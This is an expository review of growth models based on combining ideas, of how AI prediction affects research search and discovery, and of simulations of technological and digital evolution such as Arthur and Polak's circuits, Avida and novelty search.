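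Both economists treat a patent as a new record. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a constant flow. Kortum's early version of the theory, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), also cites evidence that patents granted to domestic inventors showed no trend in France, Germany, Britain or the United States between 1952 and 1990. Each patent became harder to get, but the growing economy made each one more valuable, so firms kept hiring more researchers.

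Patent counts are much higher in later data. US inventors received 186,000 patents in 2019, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones prefers the total because a country can use ideas from anywhere. He calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would have made economic growth eight times as fast, but growth did not speed up anything like that much. The number of academic publications has also grown by between 3.3% and 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

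Some of the rise in patents may reflect changes in the law. Jones therefore also uses a count by Bryan Kelly and co-authors of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The number of breakthrough patents increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Between 1950 and 1990, before the largest increase in patenting, the number of patents rose in 121 of 129 technology classes.

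This evidence is stronger against a constant flow than for thin tails. Breakthrough patents fell sharply in the Second World War, stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while income growth remained much steadier. Research employment rose sixfold without a matching rise in domestic patents, which also conflicts with the simplest version of Jones's model, in which each researcher produces a constant number of patents, though other values of λ and φ allow that number to change. The gold-rush model produces a rising flow of patents without any assumption about their value.

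Thin tails also make it hard to explain why firms do research. With an exponential distribution, the best design for a product beats the second best by 1/θ on average, so the percentage lead shrinks as productivity rises. If profits depend on the percentage lead, they eventually disappear, and growth slows. Pareto draws avoid this problem because the percentage lead stays the same. Jones shows that society would still benefit from putting a constant share of its workers into research, but concedes that the model needs a new theory of profits.

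### What if each combination costs something to test?

The rate at which researchers evaluate components greatly understates the work involved. The twenty-first component adds about a million combinations to those that people can already make, and the forty-first adds about a trillion, but the model assumes that a researcher can learn the productivity of all the new combinations with the same effort in either case.

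*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that growth would slow if testing each combination used real resources, because research budgets grow exponentially while the number of combinations to test grows faster. The model then goes back to an exponentially growing number of draws from a thin-tailed distribution. Suppose that people have tested a million combinations for each product, that productivity follows an exponential distribution, and that the number of tests grows by 4.5% a year, the average rate in a sixfold rise over four decades. Doubling productivity would take about 310 years, and doubling it again would take another 620.

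*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes an even worse case. In one version of its model, the cost of generating and validating ideas rises as ideas multiply, and if it rises fast enough, the stock of knowledge stagnates or shrinks.

Jones replies that only good ideas take time to evaluate, since people can discard useless ones quickly, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. In the simplest version of the model, the number of records per researcher stays constant, which seems manageable. Research teams have also grown, perhaps because evaluating the best combinations takes more people.

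However, even a glance at each combination would take too long. At one second each, one person would need about 35,000 years to go through the combinations of 40 components, and about 37 billion years for those of 60. Researchers would have to rule out nearly all combinations without considering them individually.

That is possible only if combinations resemble each other, which conflicts with the assumption of independent draws. Suppose instead that each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount of productivity, whatever it is combined with. Researchers could then test 40 components one at a time and put all the helpful ones together, which would give them the best of a trillion combinations after 40 tests. Productivity would still grow in proportion to N, but researchers would no longer need to search through combinations. If draws are independent, testing one combination reveals nothing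 about any other. Real technologies are presumably somewhere in between. Jones leaves correlated draws to future work, but expects the results to hold if the correlation fades quickly enough.

There is some evidence for the straight-line growth that costly testing implies. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. With its 1947 level set to 1, US productivity has risen by about 0.0245 a year, so its growth rate had halved after about 40 years. In all 23 countries with long records, a straight line gave better ten-year forecasts than an exponential curve. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion for the United States with Bayesian methods. (This is Callum Jones, not Charles Jones, who wrote the recipe model.)

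Philippon mentions exponentially many draws from an exponential distribution as a possible explanation for linear productivity growth, but the numbers fit poorly. If the number of tests grew by 4.5% a year, productivity growth of 2.45% in 1947 would mean that people had tried only about six workable combinations for each product by then. A steady search through one fixed distribution also would not produce the jump around 1930, when the yearly gain in US productivity more than tripled. Philippon attributes that jump to electrification. Whether growth is linear is still disputed. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that found exponential curves fit better over longer periods.

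### A jump in research effort

Suppose researchers have evaluated 100 components, the numbers of researchers and components both grow by 2% a year, and productivity follows an exponential distribution. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, productivity doubles in about 35 years. If the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold and then kept growing by 2% a year, productivity would double in about five years. Growth would gradually return to 2% a year, but productivity would end up ten times as high as it would have been otherwise. If λ were 0.5, because of duplicated work, it would end up only about three times as high.

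With a millionfold increase and no duplication, productivity would double in less than half an hour. The formula for dN/dt allows this because, like the continuous form of the TAP equation, it sets no minimum time for a step. Jones recognises that the smartphone could not have come before electricity, radio and semiconductors, but answers that new ideas are themselves future components, which researchers must evaluate in a specific order, and that this changes nothing in the model. That holds only while researchers have a queue of components to evaluate, because once they clear it they have to wait for new ones.

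How long they wait depends on which combinations become components. Suppose there are 100 products, a round takes a year, and only the best new combination for each product becomes a component. Each round then adds at most 100 components, however many researchers there are. With an exponential distribution, productivity would rise by about the same amount every year, so its percentage growth would fall. If a fixed share of all combinations became components instead, the supply of components would explode as it does in the TAP equation, and only the length of a round would limit growth.

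## Choosing which combinations to test

Jones's model treats combinations as independent draws, but real ones often resemble each other. A molecule similar to a working drug is generally more likely to work than one picked at random. Researchers use such resemblances to predict which combinations will work. They have long relied on theory and intuition for this, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from past results. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models how better predictions would affect growth.

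### Access to ideas and the return to combinations

In the model, a researcher has access to A^φ ideas, where A is the total number of ideas and φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100 and 100 out of 10,000, so the share falls from 10% to 1% as the total grows. Economists call this the burden of knowledge.

The ideas that one researcher can use form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations. Each researcher then makes

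β(Z^θ − 1)/θ

discoveries per period. Here β measures the general productivity of research, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it helps to have more combinations. With θ = 0.1, doubling a large number of combinations raises discoveries by only about 7%. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches β log Z, which is proportional to the number of ideas the researcher can use. The table sets β to 1.

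| θ | Discoveries with 10 usable ideas | Discoveries with 100 usable ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,230 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 5.2 million |

AI can widen access to ideas, which raises φ. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of BenchSci, which searches millions of papers for reports on which antibodies work in experiments. With 10,000 ideas in total, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives each researcher 251 usable ideas instead of 100. A higher φ also raises long-run growth, which follows the same formula as component growth in Jones's model. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and they do not duplicate each other's work, the stock of ideas grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2%.

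AI can also improve predictions about which combinations will be useful, as Atomwise does for drug molecules. This raises θ, and with 100 usable ideas, an increase from 0 to 0.1 makes each researcher about 150 times as productive. Better prediction also makes teamwork more valuable. At θ = 0.1, two researchers who each know ten ideas, with none in common, make 20 discoveries if they work separately and 30 if they pool their ideas. At θ = 0, they make the same number either way.

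Agrawal and colleagues expect a higher θ to speed up growth only temporarily. They assume that θ falls towards zero as ideas accumulate, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method of prediction to handle. Growth then returns to its old rate.

If θ stayed above zero, however slightly, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. With φ = 0.5, θ = 0.1 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls until there are about 530 ideas and rises from then on. With θ = 0.01, it starts to rise at about 53,000. (These turning points are new calculations.)

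The absence of an explosion is thus an assumption of the model, not a finding. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) acknowledge that explosive growth is "trivial" to produce in models of combinatorial search, and they rule it out to keep their own model disciplined. Even the assumption in the 2017 model is too weak to prevent an explosion. For growth to settle down, θ must fall roughly as fast as the number of usable ideas rises. If θ fell only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, a researcher with 10 usable ideas would make about 25 discoveries, one with 100 would make about 10,000, and one with 1,000 would make about 100 billion. Growth would explode even though θ was approaching zero.

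### Working down a ranked list

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model individual tests, which the 2017 model does not. They start from a fixed list of candidates, such as all the molecules that might bind to a certain protein. A predictive model, which may be a theory, a hunch or an AI, gives each candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests the candidates from most to least promising and stops at the first success. If a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $1 million, the researcher gives up when the next candidate has less than a 1% chance.

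Suppose three candidates have chances of success of 50%, 20% and 10%, and the researcher tests them in that order, stopping at the first success. The first test is always run, the second is run with probability 50%, and the third with probability 40%, so the expected number of tests is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. In the reverse order it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.72 = 2.62. The chance of finding something is 64% either way, so testing the most likely candidates first saves tests on average but doesn't make success more likely.

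The savings are much larger on a long list. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are good. One researcher tests the candidates in random order. Another follows a ranking that puts five of the good ones somewhere in the top 50 and scatters the other five among the remaining 950.

| Good candidates wanted | Average tests in random order | Average tests with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 455 | 42.5 |
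| 6 | 546 | 208.5 |
| 10 | 910 | 842.5 |

Nine out of ten candidates in the ranking's top 50 are bad, but the ranking still cuts the number of tests about elevenfold for anyone who needs either one or five good candidates. Someone who needs all ten good candidates runs only 7% fewer tests, because the ranking doesn't help find the five outside the top 50.

Better prediction can even reduce the number of discoveries because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, a researcher with a sharper ranking may find fewer candidates worth testing. Suppose, going beyond their model, that ten of 1,000 candidates are good, each good one is worth $100 million on its own, and a test costs $800,000. Without a ranking, each candidate is worth $1 million on average, so the researcher tests them all, finds all ten good ones and makes a profit of $200 million. If a ranking places five of the good candidates in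 its top 50, each candidate outside the top 50 is worth only about $526,000 on average, so the researcher stops after 50 tests, with five good candidates and a profit of $460 million.

The candidate most likely to work is not always the best one to test first. Suppose that one candidate has a 1% chance of being worth $100 million, another has a 10% chance of being worth $10 million, each test costs $100,000 and the researcher can use only one candidate. Both are worth $1 million on average. Testing the riskier one first is better because, if it works, the researcher doesn't need to test the other, whereas the riskier one is still worth testing after the safer one works. Weitzman proved in 1979, in a general model of search, that riskier options should come first when other things are equal.

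A researcher may also test an unlikely candidate because the result would improve the ranking. Failed tests help improve it too, but Agrawal and colleagues note that many of their results stay in laboratory notebooks, where other researchers can't learn from them or train AI models on them.

### Near and distant combinations

A competing firm may use better predictions to try riskier combinations or to make safe ones faster. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, distant combinations are less likely to work but add more to knowledge when they do. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation replaces its own.

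AI does a share of the research tasks and makes distant combinations relatively easier to reach. In the baseline simulation, searching one unit further across the space of ideas cuts the rate of discovery by 63% without AI, but by only 39% when AI does half the tasks. This encourages firms to search further away. But AI also helps their rivals, and cheaper research attracts new firms, so each monopoly ends sooner. A distant discovery shortens the discovering firm's monopoly even more, because it opens up more opportunities for others.

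Whether firms search further away depends on which effect is stronger. If distant discoveries opened up no more opportunities than near ones, more automation would never shorten the distance. In the baseline simulation, distant discoveries open up more. Distance rises until AI does about 80% of the tasks and then falls, while knowledge grows ever faster. In another simulation, where distant discoveries open up even more opportunities and new firms enter more easily, distance peaks when AI does 25% of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70%. These percentages depend too heavily on the simulation settings to serve as forecasts.

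The model also implies that firms generally search too close to what they know. Unless a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by more than about 172%, society would gain if all firms searched slightly further out, because each firm ignores the value of later discoveries to everyone else.

Other theories predict a different order of events. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the economist Joshua Gans modelled AI as a tool for filling gaps between known results, and found that moderately capable AI favours incremental research while highly capable AI favours novel research. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, likewise expects variety to shrink before it grows. Ghafouri argues that AI first makes everyone's work more alike, and that the resulting shared language then makes it easier to combine ideas from different fields, provided that people select and edit what AI produces.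 The paper is conceptual and presents no new data.

### What researchers have done with AI so far

Papers that use AI tend to make more unusual combinations. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared papers that used AI with a random sample of other papers, over a million in total, published between 2004 and 2024. It counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited. Depending on the measure, AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools had the largest advantage in new combinations, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did relatively better at introducing new terms.

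This doesn't show that AI suggested the combinations. An ecologist who uses a neural network to count birds is already combining two distant fields. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) similarly distinguishes between using AI as a research method, which can support new combinations, and using generative AI to help with thinking and writing, which can repeat old patterns. The little evidence on the second use is less encouraging. Ding and colleagues cite a study of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, which found that those written with AI were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

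Science as a whole may also become narrower while individual papers become more unusual. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study of 41.3 million natural science papers by Hao and co-authors, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations. However, AI research clustered in areas with plenty of data, and the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. If many teams apply the same kind of neural network to the same well-studied data, each paper may look like an unusual combination, but together they explore very little. The comparison of individual scientists is weaker evidence, because ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner.

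AI can draw researchers to neglected topics when it supplies data they lacked. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports Hill and Stein's 2026 study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After AlphaFold2's release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. This comparison isolates the effect of AI better than comparing users with non-users does, but it covers only one tool in one field.

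### Waiting for results

Ranking saves less time when researchers can run many tests at once. The next table shows how many testing periods pass, on average, before researchers find the first good candidate among the same 1,000.

| Tests run at the same time | Random order | With the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

If researchers can test the whole list at once, the ranking saves up to 999 tests but no time. It still matters for lists too long to test in full, such as all the combinations of 60 components.

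Testing many candidates at once also has a drawback, because researchers cannot stop at the first success or use early results to improve the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues therefore find that testing one candidate at a time is better when tests are quick, and testing many together is better when they are slow. They expect better AI to encourage investment in faster tests and in "self-driving" laboratories, where an AI picks a candidate, a robot tests it and the AI uses the result to update its ranking before picking the next.

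In their 2026 model, Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of four stages of research: finding a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it, so a tenfold improvement in any one stage raises output tenfold. This may be reasonable for the number of discoveries that a large group of scientists makes, but it doesn't describe how long one discovery takes. If design takes six months and testing takes five years, an AI that designs a candidate in a day shortens the wait from five and a half years to about five.

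These waits add up when one discovery depends on another. Suppose a technology needs a chain of four discoveries, and each test takes a year. Each discovery comes from a new list of 1,000 candidates, which nobody can draw up until the previous discovery is made. A team that tests one candidate at a time needs 364 years on average in random order and 34 years with the ranking. With unlimited research effort, a team can test a whole list at once, so the chain takes four years with or without the ranking.

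Researchers could shorten the chain only by acting on predictions before tests confirmed them. To work on all four steps at once, they would have to guess the first three results. If each guess had a 10% chance of being right, as for a candidate in the top 50, all three would be right one time in a thousand. If each had a 90% chance, all three would be right 73% of the time. Even a correct guess is not enough if the next step needs a working version of the previous invention, as engineers needed a working amplifier before they could rearrange its parts into an oscillator.

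## Arthur and Polak's simulated evolution of logic circuits

In the models described so far, a formula or a random draw determines whether a combination works. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) instead had a computer build logic circuits, whose usefulness it could check directly. A logic circuit turns inputs of 0 or 1 into outputs of 0 or 1, and its truth table lists the outputs for every possible set of inputs.

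The simulation starts with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Engineers can build every other logic circuit from NAND gates. Arthur and Polak also supplied a list of 87 needs, which are useful functions for a circuit to perform. One of the simplest is NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of the hardest is adding two eight-digit binary numbers, which takes 16 inputs and 9 outputs.

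### One step of the simulation

1. The computer picks between 2 and 12 components at random. Half of its picks come from the NAND gate and the circuits that already meet a need exactly, and nearly all the rest come from other circuits it has kept.
2. It wires them together at random, two at a time. Each input of the second circuit has a 20% chance of becoming an input of the new circuit. Otherwise it connects to a random output of the first circuit.
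3. It compares the new circuit's truth table with the needs on the list. It keeps the circuit if it matches some need better than any existing circuit does, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit at a lower cost, which depends on the number of components.
4. A circuit that passes becomes a single new component. It also replaces the circuit it has beaten, even inside other circuits.

### From a faulty circuit to a 2-bit adder

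Because the computer keeps the best approximation to each need, it can meet a need in stages. One of these approximations, TECH-712, was a faulty 2-bit adder. Given 11 and 01 (3 and 1 in binary), a correct 2-bit adder outputs 100 (4). TECH-712 combined an AND circuit with a full adder, which adds three single digits. The AND circuit outputs 1 only if both right-hand digits are 1, which is when there is a 1 to carry. The full adder adds this output to the two left-hand digits. In the example, it adds 1, 0 and 1 to get 10, the first two digits of the answer.

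TECH-712 computed these two digits correctly but not the last one. The computer later combined it with an exclusive-or (XOR) circuit, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Applying XOR to the last digits of the two numbers gives the last digit of their sum, so the result was a correct 2-bit adder.

Harsh (2011), in *Algorithmic Simulation in System Design and Innovation*, reran the original program and confirmed that it could build complex circuits. But when Harsh made it discard partly correct circuits like TECH-712, it failed to meet even fairly simple needs. Harsh also tried genetic programming, which creates new designs by mixing and mutating a population of old ones, but this never produced a full adder in about 250,000 trials. One likely reason is that the genetic program could not store a finished circuit as a component, though its population was also small and it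 represented circuits more restrictively.

### The choice of needs

Within 250,000 steps, which took about 20 hours, Arthur and Polak's simulation produced circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder and a circuit that tests whether two 4-bit numbers are equal. No single run produced all of the most complex circuits. The results depended heavily on which needs were listed.

| Needs on the list | Result |
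|---|---|
| All 87 | In some runs, no 4-bit adder until after 675,000 steps |
| 13 chosen to help with addition | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The same 13 without the full adder | No 2-bit adder in a million steps |

With a long list of needs, the program produces many kinds of circuit but takes longer to reach any particular complex one. The order of the needs matters too. In the version Harsh used, the program worked on only the next three unmet needs at a time, from simple to complex. When Harsh let it work on all 16 needs at once, it started early on the hard ones but left many of them unfinished.

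The full adder is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate technology without which a later one is very unlikely to be found. Arthur and Polak compare this to Richard Lenski's work with digital organisms, which evolved complex features only if simpler ones were rewarded first. Occasionally the 2-bit adder appeared before the full adder. In those runs, having the full adder on the list was enough, because circuits close to it were also useful in a 2-bit adder.

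### Addition and random truth tables

The truth table of an 8-bit adder has 65,536 rows with nine outputs each, or 589,824 entries. Each entry can be 0 or 1, so there are over 10^177,554 possible functions with 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and only one of them is 8-bit addition. In *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, Potter (2026) explains that the simulation handles this many possibilities by combining a few working modules at a time, which rules out most of the unpromising designs without testing them.

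Arthur and Polak are right that the computer had a negligible chance of finding the adder without stepping stones, but the odds against it were far lower than 10^177,554 to 1. A standard 8-bit adder needs only 68 NAND gates, while a count of the possible circuits shows that most functions with the same numbers of inputs and outputs need more than 30,000. Random wiring of a few dozen gates could never produce those functions, so the adder was one of far fewer possible results.

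An adder can be so small because it repeats the same full adder for each pair of digits. When Arthur and Polak used random truth tables as the complex needs, the computer often failed to meet them. Random tables also made poor stepping stones towards the ordinary needs. A random table has no pattern, so circuits that meet simpler needs are unlikely to help in building a circuit for it. Radios and computers reuse amplifiers and switches much as adders reuse full adders, but some needs, such as a cure for a particular disease, may have no simpler version to start from.

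### Bursts of invention and waves of obsolescence

Inventions came in clusters. Arthur gives the example of a full adder that appears after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders following fairly quickly. The wiring rule explains why. Suppose the computer picks a 7-bit adder and then a full adder. To make an 8-bit adder, two of the full adder's three inputs must become new inputs, with a 20% chance each. The third must connect to the carry, one of the 7-bit adder's eight outputs, with a 10% chance. Any of the three inputs can take the carry, so the chance of success is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.2%, which is very high for random wiring.

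The clusters did not add up to an explosion like the one in the TAP equation. Harsh looked for exponential progress but found that progress slowed over a run. The slowdown is partly a result of measuring progress by how closely circuits matched the needs, since a match cannot exceed 100%. Doubling the limit on components per step to 24 gave the best run, but raising it to 100 made the results worse.

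New circuits also made old ones obsolete. Suppose that only TECH-136 uses TECH-124, and the computer finds a more efficient circuit that does TECH-136's job. TECH-124 then has no use and disappears, perhaps along with some of its own components. Most of these waves of obsolescence were small and a few were large, roughly following a power law. Arthur and Polak suggest that the system is in a state of self-organized criticality, like a sandpile on which one more grain can start an avalanche of any size. The evidence is weak, because the network was too small for the waves to vary much in size. The waves were harmless, unlike the collapses in Lee and Ortega-Díaz's model, because a circuit disappeared only after something better had made it unnecessary.

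### What the experimenters supplied

Arthur and Polak acknowledge that real needs do not come as a fixed list and that engineers rarely combine things at random. Engineers avoid most bad combinations, so they should need far fewer trials than the computer, but the list reduces the computer's trials by giving it information that engineers often lack. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes invention as gathering information, each bit of which halves the number of designs left to consider. In the simulation, every test shows how many entries in the truth table are right, whereas someone whose flying machine crashes learns much less about how close it was to working.

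Tests in the simulation are also almost instant and free, with a step taking about 0.3 seconds. If each step took a day, as a quick laboratory test might, 250,000 steps would take nearly 700 years. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which circuits have to come first than about how long real inventions take.

### Simulations without a fixed list

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, let needs change along with technologies. They represent a society's technologies as one string of 0s and 1s and its needs as another. Effectiveness depends on how many single-digit edits would turn one string into the other. If the technologies are 1011 and the needs are 10111, one edit is enough, so effectiveness is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The society's resources are the length of the needs times the effectiveness, minus the length of the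 technologies times the shortfall in effectiveness. In this example, resources are 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2, or 3.2.

These resources determine how many changes the society can try in the next generation. The society adopts some changes at random and others only if they improve the match. The vast majority of societies ran out of resources and stopped changing. A few kept growing, but only when technologies and needs adapted to each other and there was enough randomness to keep disturbing the match. The model leaves out the fixed list, but it also leaves out combination, because each change affects only one digit. It therefore cannot show whether Arthur and Polak's circuits would have kept improving if the needs had changed too.

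In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) replace the list with a hash function, a fixed formula that gives structures of any size an essentially arbitrary score. Self-copying structures in their latest model still become more complex. Potter's simulation, which is more general than Arthur and Polak's, builds on Arthur's idea that a technology uses several natural phenomena. Edison's lamp, for example, used the heating of a wire by a current and the glow of hot objects.

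Hordijk and Kauffman (2022; journal version with Koppl, 2023), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, studied tools instead of needs. They ran a random TAP model from ten initial goods until it had at least 1,000 goods. Each good had a small chance of being a tool for making any other good, as a hammer is for making a table. They then looked for self-sustaining sets of goods. People can make every good in such a set starting from the initial goods, and making each one uses at least one tool from the set or the initial stock.

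If a good had less than a 0.3% chance of being a tool for any given other good, no run contained such a set. At 0.44% about half did, and above 0.6% nearly all did. The sets were large from the start. In one run with a 1% chance, the first set appeared when there were 405 goods and already included 337 of them. Removing one way of making a good usually did little damage, but in a few cases it destroyed almost the entire set.

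Hordijk and Kauffman take this as strong support for seeing the economy as a self-sustaining set. But tools have no effect on growth in their model, because a new good appears whether or not a tool for making it exists. If a good could appear only once a tool for making it existed, growth would be slower at first and might stall before a self-sustaining set could form.

### Adding more searchers

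Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, ran the circuit simulation with several searchers at once. In each trial, every searcher built circuits separately, and all of them could use the successful circuits in the next trial. There were 16 needs, and each run lasted up to 100,000 trials.

| Searchers | Runs that met all 16 needs |
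|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 |
| 8 | 20 of 20 |

With eight searchers, the average run took about 53,000 trials. The results for single searchers are inconsistent, because no run in the table met all 16 needs, but one described in the text did so in about 30,000 trials. Adding searchers increased the number of inventions, but less than proportionally. The reason is unclear. Duplicated work can explain little of the shortfall, because useful circuits are so rare that two searchers would seldom find one in the same trial.

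A much larger search could probably make up for one missing need, but not for a larger gap. Three 1-bit adders and an OR circuit make a 2-bit adder, so with enough trials a computer could find one even if the full adder were not on its list. Suppose instead that the computer must reach an 8-bit adder, that it already has a 1-bit adder and a full adder, and that each component it needs has a 1 in 30 chance of being picked. If the 2-bit to 7-bit adders are all on the list, it can add one digit at a time by wiring a full adder to the latest adder. Getting from 7 bits to 8 takes about 75,000 combinations on average, and all seven stages together take about 330,000.

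If the adders in between are not on the list and the computer keeps only complete successes, it has to attach seven full adders correctly in a single step. The wiring rule implies that this would take about 6 × 10^24 combinations. A million computers, each testing a million combinations a second, would need nearly 180,000 years. (These figures are new calculations.)

With every need on the list and enough computers to test 75,000 combinations at once, each stage would take about one round, so the 8-bit adder would take about seven. With enough computers to test about 300 billion combinations at once, the search could skip some stages, going from 1 bit to 4, then to 7 and then to 8. Four million times as much research effort would reduce the time from seven rounds to three.

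## Stepping stones in digital organisms and open-ended search

Arthur and Polak put the full adder on their list of needs because they knew it would help with larger adders. Eyes and immune systems evolved without anyone listing useful intermediate forms. Researchers have used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, to study how this can happen.

### Programs that copy themselves

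An Avida organism is a loop of instructions, each one of 26 kinds. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of one organism. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 made it copy itself and 35 did nothing. During copying, each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and the program sometimes gained or lost an instruction, so about one copy in five contained a mutation. Each new copy replaced a neighbour or its parent, so organisms that copied themselves faster gradually took over.

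An organism could earn extra running time, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The only logic operation among the 26 instructions is NAND, which was also Arthur and Polak's starting component. Performing a function that needs at least n NANDs multiplied the organism's speed by 2ⁿ. The simplest functions, such as NOT, doubled the speed. The hardest, EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings have the same digit, needs at least five NANDs and multiplied the speed by 32.

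These rewards multiplied each other. An organism that performed all eight simpler functions got about a million times as much running time as an equally long one that performed none. However, no single mutation could give the original organism even the simplest function.

### Reaching the hardest function

Each run lasted about 16,000 generations at the original organism's speed. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward.

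| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. They tested more because their programs tended to stay short and reproduce quickly. Their chance of evolving EQU was clearly far below the 46% in the first row, but it may not have been zero. If each population had a 6% chance of success, all 50 would still fail about one time in 20.

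The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, with ten populations for each. At least one population evolved EQU under every set, so no single simpler function or pair of them was necessary. The drop from 46% to 34% is small enough to be due to chance. A missing stepping stone matters much less when others can take its place. With Arthur and Polak's short list of needs, by contrast, removing the full adder alone prevented even a 2-bit adder.

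Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that can be built from simpler useful ones. They answer that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the experiment cannot show how often complex features have useful simpler versions outside Avida. For technology, the equivalent question is how often intermediate inventions are worth making for their own sake.

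### Long paths and harmful steps

Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace the full ancestry of each successful organism. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed from its parent. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. The solutions used between 17 and 43 instructions to perform the function.

In one population examined in detail, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased the organism's fitness (its expected rate of reproduction), 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. One mutation completed EQU, but only because most of the necessary instructions were already there for other reasons.

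The mutation just before the one that produced EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting program. When Lenski and colleagues reversed this mutation in the organism that performed EQU, EQU disappeared, so the mutation was necessary in that program. The last mutation before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of those five EQU depended on it.

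### Blocking the harmful mutations

Populations without harmful mutations might have found other routes, so these three cases do not show that such mutations help in the long run. In *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, Covert (2010) tested whether they do by running each mutant offspring on a separate simulated processor before it entered the population, and blocking the mutation if the offspring was less fit than its parent.

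Undoing harmful mutations leaves fewer mutations overall, which could itself slow evolution. Replacing each one with another random mutation keeps the number constant but produces more lethal mutations. Covert therefore tried five versions of the experiment, with 50 populations each. In all five, the most common organism at the end was typically less fit than in 50 unrestricted populations, and the difference was statistically significant.

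One of Covert's cases shows how a harmful mutation can help. An earlier mutation, carried by more than 10,000 organisms, had made copying slightly faster but had also made EQU difficult or impossible to evolve. The harmful mutation removed this improvement, and EQU could then evolve.

Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, also varied the conditions. The long-term benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when the mutation rate was much higher or lower, but it persisted when organisms could exchange parts of their programs. In a later account, Covert stresses that harmful mutations are extremely rarely helpful and that nobody can predict which ones will be. To benefit from them, a search therefore has to keep some unpromising versions without knowing which will matter.

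### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, went further and removed the goal from the search. In one task, they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method favours networks that bring the robot close to the exit. If a dead end lies right beside the exit, the robots drive into it and stay there, because any way out would first take them further from the exit. Researchers call a goal *deceptive* when improving on the obvious measure of progress leads the search away from it.

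Novelty search favours robots that end up somewhere new, regardless of their distance from the exit. A robot's score is the average distance between its final position and the nearest positions other robots have reached. If the method uses the three nearest and they are 1, 2 and 6 metres away, the score is 3. A robot in a crowded dead end scores close to zero, so the search moves on to other parts of the maze and eventually reaches the exit.

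Novelty search needed significantly fewer trials than goal-directed search. In harder mazes, goal-directed search almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search did better at evolving a two-legged walker.

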